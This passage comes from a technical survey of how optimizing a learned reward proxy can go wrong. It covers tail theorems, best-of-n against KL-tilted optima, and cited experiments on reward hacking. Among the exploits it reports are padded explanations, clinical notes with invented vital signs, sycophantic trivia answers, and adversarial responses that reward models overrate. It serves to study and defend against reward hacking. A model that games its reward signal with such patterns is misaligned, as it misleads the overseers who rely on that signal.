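The fourth theorem of Kwa and colleagues makes a strong promise about independent error. If error and true reward are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit and the score is continuous, then the expected true reward of the proxy optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero. (The formal statement omits independence, though the heading above it includes it. It is needed: with a Gaussian true reward, the reversed proxy r̂ = −r meets every other condition and drives true reward down without limit.)

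The theorem is true if the moment-generating functions of both parts are finite at every positive θ. This follows from factorization. For any level L, the odds under the tilt in r of a true reward below L against one above L + 1 shrink at least as fast as exp(−θ), so the tilted distribution eventually moves past every level. The paper's proof instead splits outputs at the median score, and its last step assumes the conclusion, that the expected true reward is infinite.

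But their definition of a light tail also includes exponential tails, for which the theorem fails. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1 and the true reward is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1. For θ of 1 or more, the normalizing constant is infinite and no proxy optimum exists, so β cannot go to zero. The optima with θ below 1 still cover every KL budget.

| θ | KL divergence (nats) | Part spent on true reward | Gain in true reward | Excess error | Share of the worst case |
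|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 2.71 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 7.10 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 94.9 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.995 |

True reward levels off at a gain of 1. However large the budget, at most half a nat of it goes to true reward.

The component with the heavier exponential tail dominates at large budgets. If the true reward is also exponential, with mean 1/2, its expected value levels off at 1 while the expected error grows without limit. If its mean is 2, the tilt is defined only for θ < 1/2, and as θ approaches 1/2, the expected error levels off at 2 while the expected true reward grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post from which the paper grew, gives error tails lighter than exponential as the safer condition for a related model of optimization.

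Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the border in the same place in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They describe tails by a power c, where the probability of a value exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−tᶜ), and call them genuinely heavy when c is below 1.

For a language model every error is bounded, so the theorem's guarantee holds in the limit, but the KL budget needed to approach that limit can be too large to be useful. For example, suppose the error from earlier, which exceeds t with probability t⁻³, is capped at 1,000 and added to an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation 1. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.76. Yet at 1 nat, optimizing the proxy raises the true reward by only 0.02, compared with 1.41 for optimizing the true reward directly. This is because a tilt of strength θ ≈ 0.02 already puts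 6% of the probability on outputs whose errors average over 900, and θ can't grow much further until the errors are concentrated near the cap. Raising the true reward by one standard deviation takes about 21 nats with this proxy, compared with half a nat for a perfect proxy.

### Selection by rank

Many results about proxy error and tails concern optimization that depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs. One such method keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. If a fraction α of reference outputs pass, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/α) from the reference. Best-of-n sampling also uses only the ranking. Stretching the score scale therefore doesn't affect which outputs either method selects, whereas an exponential tilt depends on the size of every score difference.

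Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about thresholds, again for independent error.

- Their fifth theorem concerns error that is subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. If the true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, then its expected value returns to its original mean as the threshold rises.
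- Their sixth theorem concerns error so light-tailed that the chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of exceeding t, goes to zero. If the true reward has a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value now goes to infinity.

The proof of the fifth theorem divides the possible true rewards into four ranges. Over ordinary values, the error's tail is so flat that passing the threshold gives almost no information about the true reward. Very low values and values near the threshold are too improbable to matter. In the remaining range, the true reward and the error would both have to be moderately large, which is less likely than a single very large error.

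Exponential error falls between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) solve a case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* where the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the proxy threshold passes 1, raising it further has no effect on the expected true reward. If the error has mean 1/4, the expected true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.77 and stays there. Their formula for this plateau equals the mean of the true reward tilted with strength 4, which is one over the error's mean. As θ approaches 4, the expected true reward under the proxy optimum approaches the same plateau.

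Gui and colleagues bring these cases under one rule for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u of the score distribution. The expected true reward of the best of n is

∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

over u from 0 to 1. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ crowds toward the top: with n = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. They prove that this average can decline as n grows only if Q declines somewhere, and that it has no more turning points than Q.

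When the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it, the value of Q at the highest scores depends on the error's tail. A very high score might come from a good output, or from a poor one with a somewhat larger error. For Gaussian error, the larger error is less probable by a factor that grows with the score, so eventually only the best outputs could plausibly have produced such a score. For exponential tails the factor is constant. For heavy tails it approaches one, so in the limit an extreme score carries no information about the true reward.

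| Independent error, bounded true reward | True reward of best-of-n as n grows | True reward of the proxy optimum as the penalty weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Approaches its maximum | Approaches its maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails, scale b) | Approaches the mean of the tilt with strength 1/b | Approaches the same mean |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the mean under π₀ | No optimum exists |

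Gui and colleagues checked the best-of-n column by simulation, using uniformly distributed true reward, n up to 512, and six correlations between proxy and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95. Neither Gaussian nor Laplace error produced a decline at any correlation, but Student t-distributed error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom did at all six. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still technically heavy, but the decline comes after 512 samples.

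A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline in true reward but did not prevent it. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the later loss of true reward from 0.50 to 0.30. A best-of-n curve measured up to some n provably cannot rule out a decline at larger n, because a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores barely affects the curve until n is around 1/δ.

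Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. With n = 100, the KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats, and an exploit with probability one in a million under the reference rises to at most one in ten thousand. An exponential tilt has no such cap. If the exploit's score is far enough above the rest, a tilt with the same KL divergence produces it 30% of the time.

The gap is visible even in the original four-output example, where D's score is only one point above B's.

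| | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of D | Excess error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Proxy optimum | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The proxy optimum necessarily has the higher expected score, 1.06 against 1.01. It gains the extra 0.05 by producing D three times as often. Real reward models may not show so large a difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting on pools of 8,192 sampled responses, and the best gold reward grew with the amount of comparison data as it did with best-of-n. However, that experiment tests a trend in the peak gold reward and gives little evidence about what happens beyond the peak.

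### Error that depends on the true reward

A reader's review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that error and true reward are unlikely to be independent. A proxy usually works in the situations that motivated it and breaks down in others. For example, an expert's opinion of a proposal is informative until the proposal is clever enough to manipulate the expert. In reply to a different reader, who found the word "catastrophic" too strong, the authors explained that they wanted to show how optimization can fail even when error and true reward are independent. Under independence, though, neither a threshold nor a tilt can push mean true reward below its original value.

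Dependence removes that floor, and Gaussian error is enough to do it. Gui and colleagues let the standard deviation of the error vary with the true reward, σ(r), with a single largest value. As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n converges to the level at which the error is noisiest, whether that level is good or bad. The proxy optimum has the same limit, because a tilt multiplies the probability of true reward r by

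exp( θr + θ²σ²(r)/2 )

and the squared term eventually dominates.

For example, suppose outputs are bad (r = 0) or good (r = 1) with equal probability, and the proxy's error has mean zero for both, with variance 1 for bad outputs and 0.25 for good ones. The proxy's correlation with true reward is then 0.53. The proxy optimum produces good outputs 66% of the time at 0.5 nats. That share falls back to 50% at 2.2 nats and to 12% at 7.6 nats.

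In the matching simulations, where the error was noisier at low true reward, true reward fell within 512 samples for four of the six correlations. The largest drop was 1.94, on a scale where the best output is 1.73 above the average, so selection ended up worse than picking at random. One of the four proxies had a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward and a rank accuracy of 0.83. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the failure lay beyond the range tested.

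Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in a footnote. The true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had the same Gaussian distribution everywhere, true reward would go to infinity as the threshold rose. It does not when the best and worst outputs have no error, because extreme scores then come almost entirely from outputs with true reward between −1 and 1.

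The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it is 1. The noise is equally large throughout the middle range, so a higher true reward still makes a given score easier to reach, and the selected outputs concentrate at the upper edge. The proxy optimum also goes to 1. Even with this correction, the paper is right that a proxy that is exactly right about the best outputs can do far worse in the limit than one that is noisy about all of them.

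El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that expected true reward can also fall without limit. In their construction, true reward is unbounded below, and the proxy's error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward. The error distributions differ only in shape, with heavier power-law tails for worse outputs. As the threshold rises, expected true reward goes to minus infinity, but checking the error's mean and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

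Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two dependent cases in full, both for thresholds. In the first, true reward and error are jointly Gaussian with variances a and b and covariance c. When a is larger than b, the expected true reward above a high threshold m is about

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

and so grows without limit. They infer that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when tails are light. This is too broad, given the two-variance example and the footnote of Kwa and colleagues, which both have light tails. Even for joint Gaussians it relies on a being larger than b. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward, and optimizing it lowers the true reward forever.

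The proxy optimum gives the same ratio of true reward to score at every strength. But measuring by KL divergence instead of score reverses one of their conclusions. They find that positive covariance between error and true reward hurts, because error then supplies more of any given score. With variances of 1 and 0.25, raising the covariance from 0 to 0.25 lowers the true reward per point of score from 0.80 to 0.71. However, it also spreads the scores out, so reaching a high score takes less KL divergence. At a fixed KL divergence, the same increase in covariance raises the proxy optimum's gain in true reward from 89% to 94% of the largest possible.

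Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and true reward goes to zero among outputs above the threshold, even as true reward grows. They call this benign. The correlation vanishes because keeping only the outputs above the threshold leaves scores that hardly vary. By contrast, an exponential tilt shifts a joint Gaussian without changing its covariances, so the correlation under the proxy optimum is the same at every budget.

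Their second case has heavy-tailed error. True reward is exponential with mean 1, and the error tends to be larger when true reward is lower. As the threshold rises, expected true reward falls to zero, its minimum, whereas it would return to 1 if the error had the same tail but were independent. They report that the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter. This holds for a given threshold, but a lighter tail also means that fewer outputs pass it. Their formulas imply that when a small fraction α of outputs pass, expected true reward is about α, however heavy the tail is. Since the KL divergence K of this policy is ln(1/α), expected true reward falls like exp(−K).

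## How near do measured reward models and optimizers come?

All the shares calculated so far come from invented distributions. No published study seems to report the share of the worst case for a real reward model, although several have measured parts of it. To measure it directly, researchers would need the true rewards of many outputs, on the same scale as the proxy scores, to calculate both the excess error of the proxy optimum and the worst-case excess error at the same KL divergence.

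### Estimating the share from labelled samples

One set of reference outputs can supply both numbers. Draw n outputs from π₀, record each proxy score r̂ᵢ, and have people or an exact checker supply the true reward, which gives the error eᵢ. Then give each output the weight

wᵢ = exp(θr̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θr̂ⱼ)

The weighted mean error minus the plain mean error estimates the excess error of the proxy optimum, and Σ wᵢ ln(n wᵢ) estimates its KL divergence. The worst case is estimated the same way, with λeᵢ replacing θr̂ᵢ in the weights and λ chosen to give the same estimated KL divergence. The share is the proxy optimum's excess error divided by the worst case's.

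This is importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it needs roughly exp(K) samples, where K is the KL divergence of the target from the sampled distribution. The margin around this figure depends on how much ln(π/π₀) varies among the target's outputs. For Gaussian scores, the standard deviation of ln(π/π₀) is √(2K), so adding a margin of one standard deviation raises the requirement to exp(K + √(2K)) samples. That is about 55 samples for a KL budget of 2 nats, 3,500 for 5 nats, and 1.9 million for 10 nats. Each prompt needs its own set of labelled samples.

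A rule based on variance would require even more samples. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses Gaussian scores to model the noise in estimating the normalizing constant Z from a small number n of reference completions. In that model the relative variance is (exp(2K) − 1)/n, so keeping it small takes more than exp(2K) samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance is larger because it depends on squared weights, so a few huge weights dominate it, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights.

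Estimating the variance from the sample has the opposite fault. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem, even if the real error is still large. They suggest checking what fraction of the total weight belongs to the heaviest sample, since a large fraction means the estimate depends mostly on a few outputs.

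This check can also miss a rare exploit. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample in which one outcome among N has about half the target's probability. Until the sample includes that outcome, all the weights are equal and the check shows no problem.

The same happens in the four-output example. A sample with no D and the other outputs in their usual proportions gives a share of 0.33 at 0.144 nats, where the true value is 0.49, and 0.25 at 0.93 nats, where the true value is 0.70. The exp(K) rule also does not reveal the problem when D has a one-in-a-million probability under π₀. At 1.9 nats, exp(K) is only 7, but ln(π/π₀) for D is 11.5, far above its average.

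The estimated share can also be too high if the sample misses overrated outputs with ordinary scores. Including those outputs would raise the worst case but not the error of the proxy optimum.

Developers can measure a trained policy's excess error directly by labelling its outputs. They have no worst-case policy to sample from, but they can bound the worst-case excess error and so estimate what share of it their policy reaches. A second policy, trained to seek out errors within the same KL budget, would have at most the worst-case excess error, so dividing by its excess error would give an upper limit on the share. Dividing by the cruder bound M√(K/2), which is at least the worst case, would give a lower limit.

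### Available and realized error in an exact example

The five-output example from Wahi shows how far the error an optimizer produces can fall below the largest error available. The example involves no language model, but it specifies every probability and reward, so we can compute exactly what share of the largest error the optimizer produces.

Besides the proxy that overrates two rare, poor outputs, the example has a second one, which overrates the commonest output, a worthless one.

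| Proxy | KL divergence (nats) | True reward | Excess error of the proxy optimum | Worst-case excess error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare outputs | near 0 | 0.31 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.10 |
| | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | 2.66 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Overrates the commonest output | near 0 | 0.31 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.74 |
| | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

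With no limit on KL, the largest possible gap between proxy and true reward is 0.9 for both proxies. Using 0.9 as the benchmark obscures the difference between shares of 0.10 and 0.74 at small KL budgets. It also understates how extreme the strongest optimization of the first proxy is. That policy's gap of 0.53 is under 60% of 0.9, but it is 87% of the largest gap possible at the policy's KL divergence.

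Wahi also cites a production system whose revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The two measures have different scales, and the worst case can't be calculated for comparison without the KL divergence between the old and new behavior.

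### Best-of-n with real reward models

Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on fixed pools of answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Their larger dataset has 32 responses per prompt, drawn from four language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Thirteen reward models scored the responses to each task, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

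In 59 of these, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, the programming task. The table shows how far correctness fell between the best value of n and n = 32. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a reward model scores a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Fall by n = 32 (percentage points) |
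|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 |

Where the best n is 1, picking a response at random works better than using the reward model. The evidence is weaker for the last two rows, where the benefit of limiting n was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

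Selecting the best of 32 uses at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence. Within the same limit, another policy could give a wrong program every time on any prompt where at least 8% of the reference programs are wrong. If every prompt met that 8% condition and half the reference programs were right overall, the largest possible fall would be 50 points, and a fall of 17 points would be about a third of it. This ratio is the share of the worst case in the limit where the score's units are very small and the error is the true reward with its sign reversed.

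The incorrect programs that scored highest were typically about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include documentation. The failures also depended on the reference policy. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest was correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, but among those by Claude 3 Haiku, it was correct 12.7 points less often.

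In theory, a proxy can rank most outputs well and still fail among the highest-scoring ones. The observed failures were easier to spot because all six reward models ranked programs at close to chance or worse. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would improve correctness on held-out prompts. Correctness among the top-scoring programs predicted this with an AUC of 0.983 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), and ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.972. But pools of 32 reveal little about defects confined to the top 1% of scores.

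To examine the top scores more closely, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and scored them with four reward models. When the models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in correctness. The Tulu-3 8B reward model did when it saw only the answer. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The answers in the top 1% of its scores were correct 5.4 points more often than average when it saw the question, but 3.1 points less often than average when it didn't.

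The decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, so the missing question alone doesn't seem to explain it. In the condition that showed the decline, the answer had appeared as the user's message, and this unusual format may have caused some of the problem.

The MATH-500 pools contain a score and a correctness label for every answer, so estimating the share only requires putting the two on a common scale. One option is to rescale the scores so that correct answers average one point higher than incorrect ones, which makes the error uncorrelated with correctness. By the Gaussian rule above, 256 samples per problem could then be enough to estimate the share up to about 3 nats. The published best-of-n curves can't replace this estimate, because the proxy optimum depends on the size of score differences,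 which best-of-n ignores.

### Training against a proxy when the true reward is exact

Actual training can behave differently from reweighting a fixed pool. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 billion parameters against flawed proxies and scored every output with an exact true reward. The models had to cite the features of a request that explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked it. A program could determine exactly which features mattered, so it could also score the explanation.

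One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features where three were enough. After 150 training steps, the proxy score was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to an average of 0.871.

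The final gap between proxy and true reward, 0.273, directly measures the proxy's average error under a trained policy. Repeating the experiment with other software, models and settings gave gaps between 0.14 and 0.31. The loss of true reward relative to training on the exact reward varied much more, from 0.218 in the original setup to between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. The researchers could not explain the difference.

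A large average error in a proxy can be harmless if the error is nearly the same for every output, because the optimizer then has little to exploit. In the same study, a language model acting as judge rated the untrained model's explanations at 0.884, well above their true reward of 0.731. Training against this judge still raised the true reward to 0.865, almost as high as training on the exact reward did.

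Another proxy checked only the decision, not the reasons. Almost every output soon received the maximum score, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. A proxy that scores all outputs equally has π₀ as its optimum, and the true reward moved only slightly, to 0.714.

Arunkumar and colleagues did not compute a worst-case policy or compare policies at equal KL divergence, but their setup would make such a comparison unusually easy. Because the true reward is available for every output, they could train a second policy on the proxy score minus the true reward, with a KL penalty, and compare its error with the first policy's. The result would still apply only to small models on one narrow task.

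### What tail measurements reveal about the worst case

The size of the worst case depends strongly on the tail of the error, which ordinary evaluations rarely sample. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. The Pythia scores looked approximately Gaussian, while the Starling scores were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. These scores also looked approximately Gaussian, with no sign of a heavy tail.

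Because sampling misses the rarest outputs, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The sequences they found had only modest scores, and Llama would almost never produce them. The highest-scoring one had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. Selecting high-scoring outputs from Llama's ordinary samples would raise the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

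These experiments measured the proxy score, not its error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error, since otherwise heavy tails in the error and the true reward would have to cancel, which they consider unusual. But one form of cancellation seems quite plausible. If a few outputs are disastrous but receive ordinary scores, the worst-case error could be enormous without being visible in the scores. Even then, optimizing the proxy would not favor those outputs over others with the same score.

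More recent work has also concentrated on scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the upper tail of the scores for each prompt to decide how aggressively to select high-scoring responses. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls them "heavy-tailed" when many responses score close to the maximum, so its measurements do not update those of Kwa and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues study heavy tails in the usual sense, but they create them by transforming rewards or adding noise, so their experiments can't establish how common such tails are.

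A score's distribution may also be a poor guide to whether its highest values can be trusted. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores predicted where limiting n would help. It did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.355 (interval 0.13 to 0.59).

### Policies trained to find overrated outputs

If the training objective used the error as its reward, its optimum would be the worst-case policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, come close to this. They train an attacking policy to find responses that a target reward model overrates. Since they have no access to the true reward during training, they use a second reward model in its place. The attacker's reward is

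r̂₁(y) − λr̂₂(y)

where r̂₁ is the target's score, r̂₂ is the second model's score and λ is a weight between 8 and 12. This applies only if r̂₁ is above the average for the initial policy's responses. Responses below that threshold receive a large penalty.

If λ were 1 and r̂₂ were the true reward, the attacker would maximize the proxy error. With λ near 10, it mainly searches for the worst responses that the target still scores above average.

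The researchers compared this attacker with an ordinary policy trained on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a synthetic test, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. An attack succeeded if the response scored above average on the target but its true reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 training prompts, the attacker succeeded 92.9% of the time and the ordinary policy 2.9%. On test prompts, the figures were 100% and 1.3%. Many of the ordinary policy's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

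They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare pairs of responses. In this test, an attack succeeded if the reward model preferred one response and the human judge preferred the other.

| Target reward model | Attacking policy | Ordinary over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

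The weaknesses differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation.

These results are the best evidence that ordinary optimization can leave large errors unexploited. They don't show what share of the error goes unexploited, because the comparison does not hold KL divergence equal and the attacker may have moved much farther from the reference. The success rates also measure how often a response is overrated, not by how much. In the synthetic test, the attacker had a further advantage because the researchers generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most. Without this filtering, its success rate was 73.3%.

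The weight λ matters even more. When both reward models had equal weight, the setting closest to maximizing the error, the success rate was only 16.4%. The resulting policy could still have had a large error, because the strict criterion requires low true reward, and responses can be heavily overrated without being bad enough to meet it.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with true reward among ordinary responses (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it among the attacker's responses (−0.70). A correlation measured under the reference policy may therefore not hold among the outputs that an optimizer finds.

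Using a second reward model limits what the attacker can find, because the attacker is not rewarded for finding responses that both models overrate. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) replaces the second model with a network that reads the target's internal representations. One policy learns to get high scores by exploiting the target, while the network learns to tell that policy's responses from good ones. A response looks suspicious if it outscores the one people preferred but differs from it in an unusual direction in those representations. Because the network is also a substitute for the true reward, an attacker that relies on it may have less true error than the worst-case policy at the same KL divergence. Even with KL divergence matched, a comparison with this attacker would therefore give only an upper limit on the share.

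## Can the proxy be changed so that its optimum stays away from the worst case?

Developers can calibrate the proxy to remove the excess error of its optimum without correcting every output. They replace each score s with G(s), the average true reward under π₀ of outputs with that score. Tilting by score leaves these averages unchanged, so the mean of the new error, G(r̂) − r, stays at zero at every budget.

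In the four-output example, as the KL penalty weakens, the calibrated proxy's optimal policy approaches π₀ restricted to B and C, which has a true reward of 0.77, rather than the policy that always produces D.

The repair needs a label for D, which π₀ produces once in a hundred outputs. Suppose developers lower the scores of B and C to 0.77 but leave D at 2. At 0.144 nats the true reward is 0.38, compared with 0.50 after the full repair and 0.43 with no repair. The partial repair lowers the true reward because it increases D's lead over B and C.

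A more cautious rule would give any unlabelled score the highest value found among the labelled ones. D would then tie with B and C, and the policy would approach a true reward of 0.725, with D making up 2.5% of outputs. But training could no longer favor rare outputs whose high scores are accurate.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask how to spend a limited number of expert labels. In their procedure, experts label outputs drawn from a query distribution q, developers use the labels to turn the proxy into a repaired proxy r̃, and training then optimizes r̃ at strength θ. The regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the ideal one, the tilt in the true reward at the same strength, when both are judged by expected true reward minus the KL penalty. They prove that

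regret ≤ (θ/2) × C × Var_q(r − r̃)

The variance is the recalibration error, which measures how much error the repair leaves on outputs drawn from q. The coverage factor C is the largest factor by which the tilt in r̃, in r, or in any weighted average of the two exceeds q on any output. It measures how badly q undersamples outputs relative to these tilts.

The proof moves the reward gradually from r̃ to r. If t is the fraction of the way, the regret equals

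θ ∫ (1 − t) Var_t(r − r̃) dt

for t from 0 to 1, where Var_t is the variance under the tilt at that point. Each variance is at most C times the variance under q, and the weights 1 − t integrate to 1/2. What matters is therefore the error that remains on outputs the optimized policies produce, which can be much larger than the error on typical outputs of π₀.

Developers don't know r, so they cannot compute C. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead minimize C's largest value over a set of rewards that they assume contains both r and r̃. The envelope is, for each output, the highest probability that any tilt in the set gives it. For any q, the average under q of the ratio of the envelope to q is the envelope's total, so the largest ratio is at least that total. The two are equal only when q is proportional to the envelope, so the normalized envelope is the best query distribution. Yuri Shtarkov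 proved this result in 1987 for a problem in data compression.

If the set contains rewards close to the original proxy, sampling from the envelope is simple in principle. One can train a policy on the original proxy, generate outputs from it, and keep each output with a probability that is higher if the policy rarely produces it. The labels then go to the kinds of outputs that optimization moves toward, with extra weight on the rare ones. When θ is large, this can mean discarding millions of outputs for each one kept. Another option is to train a policy to sample from the envelope, but so far the researchers have tested that only on small problems where they could list every output.

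The envelope's optimality is weaker than it sounds. The envelope minimizes the coverage factor C, but the recalibration error also depends on q. To cover both, the paper replaces the recalibration error with its largest possible value, S², where S limits how unevenly r or r̃ can differ from the original proxy. But the variances in the proof can't exceed S² either, so the regret is at most θS²/2 whichever outputs the experts label. Since C is at least 1, the bound the envelope minimizes is never better than this. The case for the envelope therefore rests on the experiments and on the first bound, where good labels reduce the recalibration error. The researchers also acknowledge that developers usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the proxy.

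### How many labels rare exploits require

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a simplified case that shows the advantage most clearly. It has one good output and m equally likely bad ones, whose total probability under π₀ is ε. The proxy overrates all the bad outputs, and each label corrects the proxy only on the labelled output. If optimization is strong, even a few unlabelled bad outputs can dominate the final policy, so the experts need to label all m.

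Labelling all m bad outputs takes on the order of (m/ε) ln m labels when sampling from π₀, and m ln m when sampling from the envelope. No query distribution improves on the second rate. With 100 bad outputs and ε = 0.01, labelling them all takes about 52,000 samples from π₀ on average and at most about 1,050 from the envelope. Sampling only the bad outputs would take about 520, but would require knowing them in advance.

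Language models have too many possible outputs to label one by one, so a practical repair has to generalize from the outputs that are labelled. The researchers tested this with a model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The proxy was a second model that checked whether each note was complete. It gave credit for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes that invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert reviewers and labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the proxy's criteria.

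| After 128 training updates | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness according to the original proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Repaired with notes from π₀ | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Repaired with notes from the envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

Labels from the envelope prevented the damage, but the gain in quality over the untrained model is too small to distinguish from chance.

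The rewritten criteria suggest why the other repair failed. In one of the three runs, the criteria based on notes from π₀ generally limited a category containing a false claim to 1 point out of 2 but gave 0 points to a note without vital signs, so inventing vital signs could still raise the score. The criteria based on envelope notes gave 0 points for any invented set of measurements. After 64 updates, 13 of 64 notes contained at least three invented vital signs under the π₀ criteria, compared with none under the envelope criteria.

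In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could compute each tilt exactly. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing the original proxy at θ = 4 raised its error rate to 37.7%. Repairing the proxy with 256 labels from π₀ lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, because nearly all of those labels fell on correct answers. The same number of labels from the envelope lowered it to 2.1%.

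Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested a simpler method that skips the envelope and has experts label outputs from the policy trained on the original proxy. On clinical notes, after 64 updates, this method did at least as well as the envelope. One note in 192 contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with four for the envelope, and notes averaged 3.6 unsupported claims, compared with 4.6. On the trivia questions the envelope did better, with 2.1% errors against 4.8%.

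They reply that the envelope matters when the proxy overrates several exploits by different amounts, because the optimized policy then produces mostly the most overrated one. They simulated four bad outputs with proxy scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Regret was 4.0 before any repair and still above 3.4 after 64 labels from the optimized policy, while labels from the envelope brought it below 0.2. However, the researchers used the true rewards to decide how large the set of possible rewards should be, which developers could not do. Developers could also find the exploits one at a time by labelling and retraining repeatedly, though each round would require a new training run.

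### Assuming a correlation with the true reward

Instead of correcting the scores, developers can assume that the proxy has some correlation with the true reward and choose a policy that does well whenever this is so. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the reference policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference. To prevent this, they replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence,

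χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

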